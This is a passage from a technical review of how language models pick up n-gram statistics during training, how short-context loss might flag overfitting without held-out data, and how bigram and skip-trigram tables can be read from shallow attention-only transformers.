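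Larger models differ from smaller ones in a similar way. On Wikipedia, the distance at M = 4 rises from 0.477 for the smallest model to 0.484 for the largest, hardly changes at M = 5, and falls from 0.418 to 0.413 at M = 6.

Counts from the whole corpus include text that an early checkpoint has not yet seen. Nguyen considers this unimportant because large batches soon give a good sample of the most common n-grams. That is plausible for frequent patterns, but less so for rules with only one or two matches, which the model may not see until late in the first epoch. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which includes a study of how models learn adjective order, instead used counts only from the text seen up to each checkpoint.

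### Why the choice of rule can improve while the distance stalls

Nguyen also compared the best-fitting rule with the token that actually came next. During training, the rule's top-1 accuracy rose for every M above 1, and its distance from the actual token never increased. This was true even for the shorter rule sets, whose distance from the model had stopped falling or begun to rise.

The two rules for "the tired dog" show how this can happen. Rule A matches the full phrase and gives "slept" 0.75 and "ran" 0.25. Rule B matches "the * dog" and gives "slept" 0.25, "ran" 0.40 and "barked" 0.35. Suppose the model's prediction changes as follows.

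| | slept | ran | barked | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Late in training | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The best-fitting rule changes from B to A, but its distance from the model's prediction is 0.10 both times. If the story continues with "slept", the probability that the best-fitting rule gives to that word rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Nguyen compares the rules' predictions to a mesh in the space of all possible distributions. As the model's prediction moves through this space, its distance to the mesh can stay the same while the nearest point changes.

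He concludes that rule selection improves with training. This is true but expected, because he selects the rule closest to the model, and the model itself is getting better at predicting the text. If the set had one rule predicting each vocabulary token, the best-fitting rule would have exactly the model's accuracy at every checkpoint. The result does show that the n-gram rule sets contain better predictions for the model to move toward, except at M = 1, where there are very few rules to choose from.

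Growing confidence could also explain part of the distance curves. It moves a model's predictions away from bigram distributions, which are usually spread over many tokens, and closer to the predictions of rules with few matches, which are common at M = 6 and 7.

The trivial rule set, which ignores the context, offers a rough check. Its estimated distance fell from 0.368 after one epoch to 0.304 after four, while the distance for the full n-gram set at M = 7 hardly changed, from 0.275 to 0.274. The n-gram rules' advantage shrank from 0.093 to 0.030, so the low distance at M = 7 late in training is weak evidence that the model has learned long n-grams. The rising distance from short rules needs support from measures that depend less on confidence.

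### Correlations with n-gram probabilities

Chang and Bergen reported in 2022 that language models rely too heavily first on unigram statistics and then on bigram statistics. Chang and colleagues later extended this work to 5-grams, using 222 checkpoints from each of five training runs. At each checkpoint, they correlated the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token) with the surprisal of each n-gram model.

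The correlation with the unigram model peaked around step 1,000, when the models had trained on 33 million tokens, less than 1% of their training text. The correlations with 2-grams, 3-grams, 4-grams and 5-grams peaked later, in that order.

The models' generated text changed in the same way. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models could generally complete a sentence coherently.

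The five runs were most alike when they were closest to the unigram model. They grew less alike until they approached the 5-gram model, then more alike for the rest of training. There is only one set of token frequencies to learn, but there seem to be several ways to start using longer context.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* tests how general this order is. It covers 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Besides transformers, it includes Mamba and RWKV models, which update an internal state as they process text instead of using attention. In every family, the correlation with n-gram log-probabilities peaked at successively larger n as training progressed. From step 80 onward, predictions from the three architectures that the researchers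 trained themselves correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher.

Mamba and RWKV show that the order doesn't come from attention. The researchers suggest that it comes from next-token prediction itself. Common tokens and pairs recur in every batch, so a model trains on them steadily, while a particular 5-gram may turn up once in millions of tokens. But the timing doesn't depend only on the amount of text. The OpenWebText models generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models did, though each step covered only a quarter as many tokens.

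The study's formula for log-probabilities, which combines word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning, changes in three phases.

1. The weight on word frequency rises sharply, while the weight on 5-gram probability stays at or slightly below zero. At the end of this phase, the formula explains 86% to 98% of the variation in the model's log-probabilities.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on 5-grams rises.
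3. Both weights level off.

Larger models shift further from frequency to 5-grams than smaller ones do.

The evidence for longer n-grams is weaker than the separate peaks suggest, because n-gram probabilities overlap. The logarithm of a bigram probability is the sum of two parts,

log P(t | c) = log P(t) + log [P(t | c) / P(t)].

The bigram probability of token t after token c depends on how frequent t is overall and on how much c makes t more or less likely. Predictions based only on overall token frequency would therefore still correlate with bigram probabilities. In Chang and colleagues' data, frequency and 5-gram log-probability correlate at 0.63.

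*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tested for overall frequency and the effect of the context separately in two models, using probes, simple regressions that try to predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Overall frequency was the easiest to predict. The effect of the context was much harder to predict than the full bigram or trigram log-probability, so a good part of what looked like bigram and trigram information was frequency.

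Early in training, a language model may also predict from the preceding words while making little use of their order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) compared a small GPT-2 model's performance on grammatical tests with that of simpler predictors. The model's similarity to a unigram predictor dropped quickly. At first, the model resembled networks that ignored word order more than it resembled n-gram models, but later the n-gram models were the closer match. Nguyen's rules couldn't detect a stage in which order matters little, because they all keep the tokens in order.

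### Loss on text generated from simple counts

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated text from unigram and bigram models of the Pile and measured how well Pythia models predicted it at different points in training. Each token in the bigram text depends only on the one before it, so a model that relies on bigram statistics predicts the text well, while a model that relies on longer patterns is misled by them.

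The loss on such text fell and then rose, as one would expect if the models relied first on simple statistics and then on more complex ones. Later in training it fell again, to an even lower level. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, meaning that the models use the prompt to identify what kind of text it contains.

A network that relies on simple statistics should meet two criteria. Removing all the more complex structure from its input should not hurt its performance, and changing the simple statistics should change its answer. The experiment with generated text tests the first criterion. Another experiment tested the second on image classifiers, by editing pictures of one class so that their pixel values had the statistics of another class. Between about steps 16 and 4,096 of training, the networks tended to assign the edited pictures to the new class,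 most strongly at step 512. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the simple statistics affected the answer. For language models, however, the generated-text experiment shows only that simple statistics were enough to predict simple text.

### Stages in two-layer transformers

In very small transformers, researchers can compare changes in predictions with changes in attention heads. For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights on part of the Pile.

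They divided the training run into stages using the local learning coefficient, not n-grams. This coefficient is lower when there are more ways to vary the weights slightly without changing the loss. They estimated it at each checkpoint, placed the stage boundaries where its curve briefly flattened, and then looked for what had changed in each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions approach the bigram counts |
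| 900 to 6,500 | The model starts to use token positions and improves on common 3-grams and 4-grams |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of the first stage, the cross-entropy between the bigram counts and the model's predictions was only 0.3 above its minimum. This excess is the KL divergence from the bigram rule to the model, so by Pinsker's inequality the average variational distance is at most the square root of half the excess, or about 0.39. Nguyen's finished TinyStories model was 0.738 from its best-fitting rule at M = 1, which is almost always the bigram rule. The models and texts are too different for a close comparison, but a gap this large suggests that a model can resemble bigram counts much more closely early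 in training than at the end.

For longer n-grams, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's loss on the last token of common n-grams with its loss on ordinary text cut to the same length. In the second stage, the loss on common 3-grams and 4-grams fell sharply relative to the loss on ordinary text. The model begins to depend on token positions in this stage, and it needs them to tell the previous token from earlier ones.

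Previous-token heads and induction heads work together to continue patterns from the prompt, so in the last two active stages the model uses more than counts from the training text. Other training runs went through similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues describe their results as case studies and don't claim that all transformers develop this way.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed individual heads in the same kind of model. At first, heads in both layers independently memorized simple multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps. From about the third stage on, some first-layer heads lost part of this information and began to support second-layer heads that handled more complex patterns, such as nested brackets.

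The researchers checked this by disabling heads, which means replacing each one's output with its average. Disabling one first-layer head at step 8,500 affected a different set of multigrams than disabling it at the end of training, when it mostly damaged closing brackets. Between steps 8,500 and 50,000, some multigrams moved from first-layer to second-layer heads.

### How far the measures agree

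All the studies that compare several values of n find that agreement with short n-grams comes before agreement with longer ones. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) and *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) report a similar sequence of plateaus on synthetic Markov data. Nguyen's turning points also fit Chang and colleagues' correlations well. Those correlations peak and then decline for every n up to 5. A 5-gram model uses four tokens of context, which is the largest M for which Nguyen finds a clear late rise in distance.

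This agreement is informative because the measures have different weaknesses. Variational distance compares whole distributions but depends on confidence, and Nguyen's version also chooses a new rule at every position. The correlations use fixed n-gram models and are much less sensitive to confidence. If a model sharpened all its predictions in the same way, its log-probabilities would still rise and fall with the n-gram ones. But the correlations use only the probability of the word that occurred. Belrose and colleagues measure loss on generated text, which doesn't require matching individual predictions, but the text is unlike human writing.

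Confidence and free choice of rules therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and the basic order is well established for natural language, at least up to 5-grams. The evidence for longer n-grams comes mainly from Nguyen's curves for M = 6 and 7, where his method is least reliable.

The stages also overlap. Correlations rise and fall gradually, and a model can improve on 4-grams while it is still learning rare bigrams. Even in the two-layer transformer, the heads that later continued patterns from the prompt began to interact in the second stage, before this measurably affected the predictions.

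### Are the short rules abandoned?

Nguyen writes that more complex rules eventually replace easier ones. His distance curves can't show this, because a model's distance from a short rule also grows when the model keeps the rule's statistics and adds to them.

Suppose "dog" follows "tired" half the time in the training text and "big" the other half, and "slept" comes next 80% of the time after "tired dog" and 20% of the time after "big dog". The bigram rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.5 after "dog". A model that has learned both longer contexts perfectly gives 0.8 or 0.2, so its distance from the bigram rule is always 0.3 (if it spreads the remaining probability like the bigram rule does). Its average prediction for "slept" after "dog" is still exactly 0.5, so it has kept the information in the bigram rule.

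A better test would be to average the model's predictions over all occurrences of a token and compare the average with the bigram counts. If the individual predictions moved away from the counts, the model would be refining the bigram statistics if the average stayed close, and losing them if the average moved away too.

Several results suggest that models mostly keep the short-context statistics. The clearest is the second fall in loss on Belrose and colleagues' bigram text. A model could learn from the prompt that only the last token matters, but it could hardly learn the bigram counts from it, because most tokens occur too few times in a prompt to show what usually follows them. The model presumably improved because it still had the corpus-wide counts and used the prompt to decide when to apply them.

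*Finding Structure in Language Models* reports that in the last phase of training, context begins to affect trigram predictions while unigram and bigram predictions stay relatively stable. In the regressions of *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, word frequency keeps a positive weight to the end of training, so the models still give more probability to common words than the 5-gram probabilities alone would predict. The same paper cites evidence that circuits for bigram prediction persist throughout training, although they become less effective and less distinct.

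Chang and colleagues studied what they call forgetting, a long-term rise in the surprisal of a particular token. Forgetting was less common for tokens with a high 5-gram probability, and 5-gram probability predicted it better than token frequency did. They describe training as a process in which models learn n-grams early and then gradually refine the less likely ones.

Some of this forgetting corrects early overestimates. Of 122 tokens that the models seemed to learn very early despite a very low 5-gram probability, 89% had their lowest surprisal in the first 1,000 steps and later became much more surprising. For example, a model may first give a common word in an unusual place a moderate probability because the word is common overall, and then learn that it rarely occurs in that context. The prediction for this token gets worse even though predictions for such contexts improve on average.

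Individual parts of a model can still lose simple rules, as the first-layer heads in Wang and colleagues' study did. Some of those multigrams moved to the second layer, so a rule lost from one head isn't necessarily lost from the whole model. But a small transformer may not have enough capacity to learn complex patterns without losing some simple ones.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the model adds to the short rules it has learned rather than abandoning them. It is therefore normal for its predictions to move further from those of short rules during training on natural text, and this does not indicate a problem. A rise in the model's own loss when it receives only short contexts is different, and Nguyen proposes it as a warning of overfitting.

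## Detecting overfitting without held-out data

Developers usually detect overfitting by tracking a model's loss on text kept out of training. Nguyen proposes measuring loss on the training text instead, with each context cut to a few tokens, and stopping training when this loss begins to rise. His evidence is one experiment in which the short-context loss rose in a model that was overfitting. He reports no comparison with a model that was not overfitting, and no independent test of the method seems to have been published.

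### Running the test

1. Before training, draw a fixed sample of short passages from the training text, each n + 1 tokens long.
2. At regular intervals during training, give the model the first n tokens of each passage with nothing before them, and record its loss on the last token.
3. Average the losses. When the average begins to rise, stop and go back to the checkpoint where it was lowest.

If a training story contains "the tired dog slept" and n is 2, the model receives only "tired dog", and its loss depends on the probability it gives to "slept".

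The test takes roughly as much computation as one training step. A single pass over eight tokens of text gives the losses for all context lengths from 1 to 7. A sample of 100,000 such passes contains 800,000 tokens, about as many as three of Nguyen's training batches, but evaluation takes less computation per token because it skips the weight updates.

*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) states the standard view that performance on the training data alone cannot reveal overfitting. Cutting the contexts to two or three tokens avoids this problem because so few tokens rarely identify a particular story. A model that has memorized its training stories has a very low loss on them when given the text from the beginning, but memorization helps it much less when the context is only "tired dog".

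### The experiment

Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten epochs and measured its loss on training and validation text. With the full context, the training loss fell while the validation loss rose, which is ordinary overfitting. With contexts of one to seven tokens, the two losses stayed close together, and with two to seven tokens, both eventually rose.

When the short-context training loss rises, the model's predictions from n tokens are moving away from the n-gram counts. This is because the loss over the whole training text equals a minimum fixed by the counts plus the average KL divergence from the counts to those predictions, so only the divergence can change during training.

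Nguyen gives no figures for how closely the rise in short-context loss coincides with the lowest validation loss, although a stopping rule depends on this. He also tried only one model size, one dataset and one training recipe in this experiment.

### Does memorization crowd out short contexts?

Nguyen's explanation is that an overfitting model uses capacity to memorize long contexts, which leaves less for learning the statistics of shorter ones. This would also explain why the model gets worse on new stories, where only parts of the context match anything in the training text.

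It isn't clear that the model was short of capacity, since it had about three weights for every token in TinyStories. Larger models also tend to overfit more, whereas they should overfit less if a lack of capacity were the main cause. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) trained models of several sizes on 200 million tokens of web text. The 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than the 600-million-weight model, even with the number of epochs and the learning rate tuned for each size. A weaker version of Nguyen's explanation is more plausible, in which the weight updates that help a model memorize a passage may also disturb its predictions for short contexts, even if it has capacity to spare.

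Overconfidence could produce the same curves. Repeated training makes a model assign very high probabilities to its top predictions, and these may remain too high when most of the context is missing. One could check this by rescaling the model's scores at each checkpoint by a single number, chosen to minimize the short-context loss. If this removed the rise in that loss, the model would still have the right statistics, but its predictions would be overconfident.

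A third possibility is that the model memorizes the places where the text was cut into training sequences. Almost all its training examples of predicting from n tokens in the middle of a story come from these cuts. The cuts were the same in every epoch, so the model saw the same examples ten times. For n = 1, common tokens occur in many of these examples, so the examples are fairly representative of what follows them. Each longer context occurs in fewer examples, and the model could memorize the one continuation it saw. This might explain why Nguyen reports a rise only for two or more tokens.

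*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a technique that would help test this idea. It repacks the documents into new sequences every epoch, which also reduces overfitting in general. If a model trained this way still overfitted but its short-context loss no longer rose, the fixed cuts would be the likely cause of the rise in Nguyen's experiment.

### False alarms

During training, a model's full-context predictions normally become less like those of rules that use only a short context. This doesn't by itself raise the short-context loss, because the model can keep the short-context statistics while also learning to use longer contexts.

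However, only about one in 300 positions in Nguyen's training sequences has seven or fewer tokens before it because of a cut. Learning to use long contexts well could therefore make the predictions for such inputs worse even while the model is still improving on new text, in which case stopping training would be a mistake.

The most direct way to rule this out would be to train the same model for the same number of steps on text that never repeats. If its short-context loss also rose, the rise would not be a sign of overfitting. One could also train on half as much text. A rise caused by repetition should then begin after fewer steps, while one caused by learning to use long contexts should begin at about the same step.

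In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) made the first of these comparisons for the ordinary validation loss. They generated artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, and trained transformers on either a small repeated sample or abundant data. With abundant data, the validation loss rose by at most 0.004 after its minimum. With 2 million repeated tokens, the models overfitted even though only the last token could help them predict new text.

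The same setup would be good for testing Nguyen's method because the correct probabilities are known. A researcher could give an overfitted model a single token and check whether its prediction had become worse. If it had not, the short-context loss would have failed to detect a clear case of overfitting.

### Overfitting that the test could miss

The method assumes that a model overfits by memorizing long contexts, but models can also overfit on short ones. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers with added tables that store a learned vector for each recent pair or triple of tokens. The gap between validation and training loss widened sharply when the training text began to repeat, and again at the start of each later epoch. The gap was largest after rare pairs and triples, and switching off their table entries narrowed it.

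Suppose a triple occurs once in the training text, followed by "slept". If the model memorizes this, its short-context loss on the training text falls, but its loss on new text rises whenever something else follows the triple. Someone using Nguyen's method would see a falling loss and continue training. Yu and colleagues did not test the method, so this failure is only a prediction.

An ordinary transformer could fail in the same way with six- or seven-token contexts, many of which occur only once in the training text. In Nguyen's experiment, the training and validation curves stayed close together even at seven tokens, so the effect can't have been large. It could be larger with less text or more epochs.

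### Choosing the context length and the threshold

Nguyen doesn't recommend a particular context length or say how large a rise should count as overfitting. A single token is a poor choice because he reports no rise for it, and so are very long contexts, because a model can memorize what follows them. Two to four tokens therefore seem a sensible starting point. Before training, one could check what share of the sampled contexts of each length occur only once in the training text, and avoid lengths for which that share is high.

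A small rise in the short-context loss may be noise. Evaluating on the same passages every time removes some of it, and waiting for several bad evaluations in a row also helps. Shin and Kim tested such a waiting rule on the ordinary validation loss and found that stopping after five evaluations without improvement identified the run's lowest point in 172 of 174 runs. On their larger real corpora, five evaluations took about three epochs, so waiting requires extra computation. The short-context loss may need a different waiting period, especially if its curve is flatter.

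Checking a threshold requires comparing it with the loss on new text. One can therefore choose the threshold in a few trial runs that have a held-out set, then use it in similar runs without one. It is unknown how well a threshold would carry over to another dataset or model size.

If the learning rate shrinks on a fixed schedule, as it did in Nguyen's experiments, stopping early skips the final phase of small updates. It may then be better to use the test to choose a number of epochs and train again with a schedule that ends there.

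### Other signals from the training data

A better-tested alternative uses gradients, which indicate how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, stop training when the gradients are so small that they could easily be noise from having a limited sample of data. With D weights and batches of m examples, their rule is to stop when

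(1/D) Σ m gₖ² / sₖ² < 1,

where gₖ is the batch's average gradient for weight k and sₖ² is its variance between examples. If the true gradient were zero, gₖ² would average sₖ²/m, and each term in the sum would average 1. A value below 1 therefore suggests that the batch contains little information about how to improve the model on new data.

The gradient rule was most useful when data was scarce. On a medical dataset with 200 training examples, holding out 60 left only 140 for training, and the loss on those 60 never rose to show when to stop. Training on all 200 with the gradient rule gave a lower test loss than training on the 140 ever reached. The rule also worked reasonably well on a network with about 12 million weights that classified handwritten digits. But it stopped too early when the model was not going to overfit. Mahsereci and colleagues did not test it on language models.

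*Channel-Wise Early Stopping without a Validation Set via NNK Polytope Interpolation* (2021) argues that this rule needs tuning and doesn't carry over to optimizers with momentum, which combine the current gradient with earlier ones. The momentum problem is a serious limitation for language models because developers usually train them with such optimizers, as Nguyen did.

The method most similar to Nguyen's measures copying. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples. After each epoch, they gave the model the beginning of a training passage and compared its continuation with the real one. Their score is the percentage of 4-, 5- and 6-grams that match, in any order. They stopped training when the average score exceeded 20.

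For the six models in the main comparison, the rule reduced the share of passages reproduced word for word from an average of 18.4% to 8.3%. Task performance was 7.8% below the best achieved. The rule is designed to prevent copying, not to find the lowest validation loss, and a lot of copying began before validation loss reached its minimum.

That timing is also a problem for Nguyen's explanation. If a model can memorize many passages while still improving on new text, memorization alone isn't a reason to stop training. Shin and Kim also found that more memorization doesn't always mean more overfitting. When they replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones while training on artificial text, the models reproduced more training passages word for word, but their validation loss often rose less later in training.

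### When a stopping rule is needed

Such a rule is of little use when a model trains on each piece of text only once, because its loss on each new batch, measured before the weights are updated, is already a loss on unseen text, apart from duplicates. Yu and colleagues note that large-scale pretraining rarely repeats data, while fine-tuning often makes several passes over small, expensive datasets.

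Repetition may become more common in pretraining as well. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by 3% while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating text for up to four epochs was almost as good as using the same amount of new text.

But with small datasets, overfitting can begin early and become severe. Shin and Kim trained 336-million-weight models on ten real corpora of 2.3 to 7.4 million tokens, and the validation loss was lowest after about two to seven epochs. Their results for Korean web text imply that the loss had risen about 2.5 from its minimum by the end of training (roughly 22 epochs). An increase of that size cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about a twelfth of what it was.

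Even then, a held-out set is usually the better choice. The 100 validation stories that Nguyen used to measure agreement are less than 0.01% of the size of TinyStories. Holding out that much text barely reduces the training data and allows a direct measurement of the loss on new text. Nguyen's method is more attractive when every example is needed for training, or when the held-out text contains copies of training passages that make its loss misleadingly low.

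Developers can also reduce the harm from overfitting instead of stopping training early. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies ways to alter the text between epochs. Kim and colleagues got better results from repeated data by using much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. The best setting for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one.

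Averaging the scores of several separately trained models improved the results further. The models that worked best in a large group had trained for more epochs, with less weight decay, than the best single model. Each model overfitted more on its own, but their average predicted new text better. Stopping each model at its own lowest loss would have made the group worse.

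## Reading bigrams and skip-trigrams from the weights of shallow transformers

Researchers can also derive rules from a transformer's weights instead of its predictions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how to do this for attention-only transformers (those without MLP layers) with up to two layers. Their tables for one-layer models are accurate, but a list of skip-trigrams taken from the tables can still misdescribe the model, because each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in the context.

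### No layers: a table of bigram scores

A transformer without layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. If e_B is the embedding vector of the current token B, and u_C is the unembedding vector of a possible next token C, the score of C is their dot product:

score(C | B) = u_C · e_B.

Calculating the score for every pair of tokens gives a table with one row per current token and one column per next token.

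This model can't use earlier tokens, so on its training text it can do no better than the bigram rule. Its best table contains the logarithms of the bigram probabilities. In the three-sentence corpus about Sam, "am" is twice as common as "do" after "I", so the score for "am" should be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The other words never follow "I", but no finite score gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so the model can only approach the bigram probabilities.

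The table is also far larger than the set of weights that produces it. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in Elhage and colleagues' models, the table has 2.5 billion entries. If the vectors had 800 numbers each, the model would have only 80 million weights to produce those entries. The model therefore has to store a compressed version of the bigram statistics.

Every transformer contains a table like this, because the embedding of the current token stays in the residual stream until the unembedding. In larger models the table doesn't match the bigram counts, because other parts of the model supply some of the same information. Elhage and colleagues found that the table often covers bigrams that general grammatical rules don't explain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

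### One layer: where a head attends and what it predicts

An attention head compares the current token B with each token A in the context, including B itself. It multiplies the embedding of B by a matrix W_Q to get a query and the embedding of A by a matrix W_K to get a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

QK(B, A) = (W_Q e_B) · (W_K e_A).

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If A_j is the token at position j, its weight is

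a_j = exp(QK(B, A_j)) / Σ_k exp(QK(B, A_k)),

with the sum running over all positions up to the current one.

The head also multiplies each token's embedding by two more matrices, W_V and W_O, and adds the results to the residual stream in proportion to the weights. The unembedding converts this addition into scores. If a source token A had all of the head's attention, it would change the score of C by

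OV(A, C) = u_C · (W_O W_V e_A).

The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so one can add up the contributions separately:

score(C) = u_C · e_B + Σ_heads Σ_j a_j × OV(A_j, C).

The first term is the bigram table again. Each head adds a query-key (QK) table, which determines where it attends, and an output-value (OV) table, which determines how each attended token changes the prediction. The formulas leave out token positions and layer normalization, which rescales the vectors in the residual stream.

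One can read a skip-trigram from the tables by finding a source token with a large entry in both. In one example from Elhage and colleagues, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. The QK table has a large entry for the current token "K" and the source token "Israel", and the OV table has a large entry for the source "Israel" and the output "nes". If the head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Israel" and the OV entry is 3, the score of "nes" rises by 2.7. This multiplies by about 15 its odds relative to any token whose score the head doesn't change.

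A skip-trigram of this kind contributes to a score that other parts of the model also affect, while each of Nguyen's rules supplies a complete distribution. Unlike those rules, it can lower a probability as well as raise it. Any number of tokens can separate "Israel" from "K", while a wildcard in one of Nguyen's templates stands for exactly one token.

### What the tables of trained models contain

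Most heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. In such a head's OV table, a token raises its own score. In its QK table, current tokens have high attention scores for source tokens that could plausibly come next. The head therefore repeats earlier tokens, but mostly where they fit. For example, a document may contain the word "lambda". If the model later reads a dollar sign and a backslash, which often introduce a symbol in the typesetting language LaTeX, the head predicts "lambda" again.

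Some copying deals with quirks of the tokenizer. "Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space, as at the start of a paragraph, the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and predict "alph".

Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV table to detect copying automatically. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that changes the scores by a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that a group of tokens raises its own scores. Random tables have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in one model had largely positive eigenvalues.

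Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying on average, but they don't guarantee that every token raises its own score. For example, in a table for two tokens, the first might change the scores of the first and second by −1 and 2, and the second might change them by −3 and 4. The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own score.

A few heads attend mainly by position, for instance to the previous token. With such a head, the model can use ordinary trigrams, in which A comes directly before B. But the model adds the effects of A and B, so it can't store a separate prediction for every pair as a trigram table does.

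Reading the tables is laborious because a model with 12 heads has 24 of them plus the bigram table, with more than 60 billion entries in total. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to that of a giant linear regression, where the procedure is clear but no one can keep all the numbers in mind.

Individual entries are also hard to interpret. Adding the same constant to all the attention scores for one current token leaves its attention weights unchanged, so a score of 4 for "K" and a score of 4 for "in" aren't comparable. A small entry doesn't show that the model ignores a pattern either, because another head may handle it.

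### Errors that the two tables force

For a given source token A, a head's effect on the score of C is an attention weight, which doesn't depend on C, times an OV entry, which doesn't depend on B, so the head can't set the effect separately for each combination of B and C. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that raises the probability of both must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

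Suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.8 when the current token is "in" and 0.6 when it is "at", and the OV entries for "keep" are 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". When the current token is "in", the head adds 2.4 to the score for "mind" and 1.6 to the score for "bay". When it is "at", the head adds 1.8 to the score for "mind" and 1.2 to the score for "bay".

| Current token | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|
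| in | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| at | +1.8 | +1.2 |

The additions in the two rows always have the same ratio, here 3 to 2. With these numbers, the head adds more to "mind" than to "bay" even after "at".

The bigram table can offset much of the effect of these errors. If "bay" already has a very low score after "in", adding 1.6 still leaves it improbable. A model could also use one head for "in mind" and another for "at bay", but that would take up a head it could use for other patterns. Elhage and colleagues think accepting these errors is probably better for the model overall. They often found such errors in the weights but did not measure how much the errors increase the loss.

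Despite that gap, the errors are a good reason to read weights. Someone comparing predictions with counts might notice that a model overrates "keep … in bay" but would have no reason to connect this with "keep … at bay". The tables show the connection, so people can look for similar errors before the model makes them.

### Why a list of skip-trigrams can't replace the model

Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. This description is false as an exact mathematical claim. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) credits Buck Shlegeris with pointing out in 2023 that such a transformer can represent more than a set of skip-trigrams can.

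The difference comes from the softmax. A list of skip-trigrams would give each pattern "A … B C" a fixed strength. In a transformer, the strength depends on the attention weight of A, and the denominator of this weight includes a term for every other token in the context. The table shows the effect on a source token with an attention score of 2 and an OV entry of 3.

| Other tokens in the context | Weight on the source token | Addition to the score of C |
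|---|---|---|
| nine with a score of 0 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| eight with a score of 0 and one with a score of 4 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 2,047 with a score of 0 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The pattern multiplies the odds of C by 3.9 in the first context but by only 1.4 in the second, even though the QK and OV entries for A are the same in both.

This dependence lets a transformer solve tasks that no set of skip-trigrams can solve. One such task uses a language of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. T and F are equally likely given only the first letter or only the second, so the model has to combine information from both letters.

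Skip-trigrams can only add up separate effects. Let a, b, c, d and q be the amounts by which A, B, C, D and Q each favor T over F. To get "ACQT" and "BDQT" right, a + c + q and b + d + q must both be positive, so their sum, a + b + c + d + 2q, must be positive. To get "ADQF" and "BCQF" right, a + d + q and b + c + q must both be negative, so the same sum must also be negative, which is impossible.

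Two attention heads can solve the task with the following attention scores and outputs when the current token is Q.

| Token | Score, head 1 | Output, head 1 | Score, head 2 | Output, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | raises T | 0 | raises F |
| D | 0 | raises F | 0 | raises T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

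After "ACQ", head 1 puts nearly all its weight on C and makes T more likely, while head 2 puts nearly all its weight on A and doesn't affect the prediction. After "BCQ", head 1 attends to B and doesn't affect the prediction, while head 2 attends to C and makes F more likely.

A and B determine which of two equally strong skip-trigrams applies, "C … Q T" in one head or "C … Q F" in the other. But A and B have no direct effect on any output, so someone searching these tables for large OV entries would miss them and might conclude that the two skip-trigrams cancel out. A head in a real language model could work similarly. For example, it might hold word associations that are useful in news articles but have little effect in computer code, because there the head attends to programming keywords that have no direct effect on the output.

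Patterns with one more token would be enough for the four strings. But every attention weight depends on all the tokens in the context, so for any fixed pattern length, one attention layer can solve other tasks that the patterns can't.

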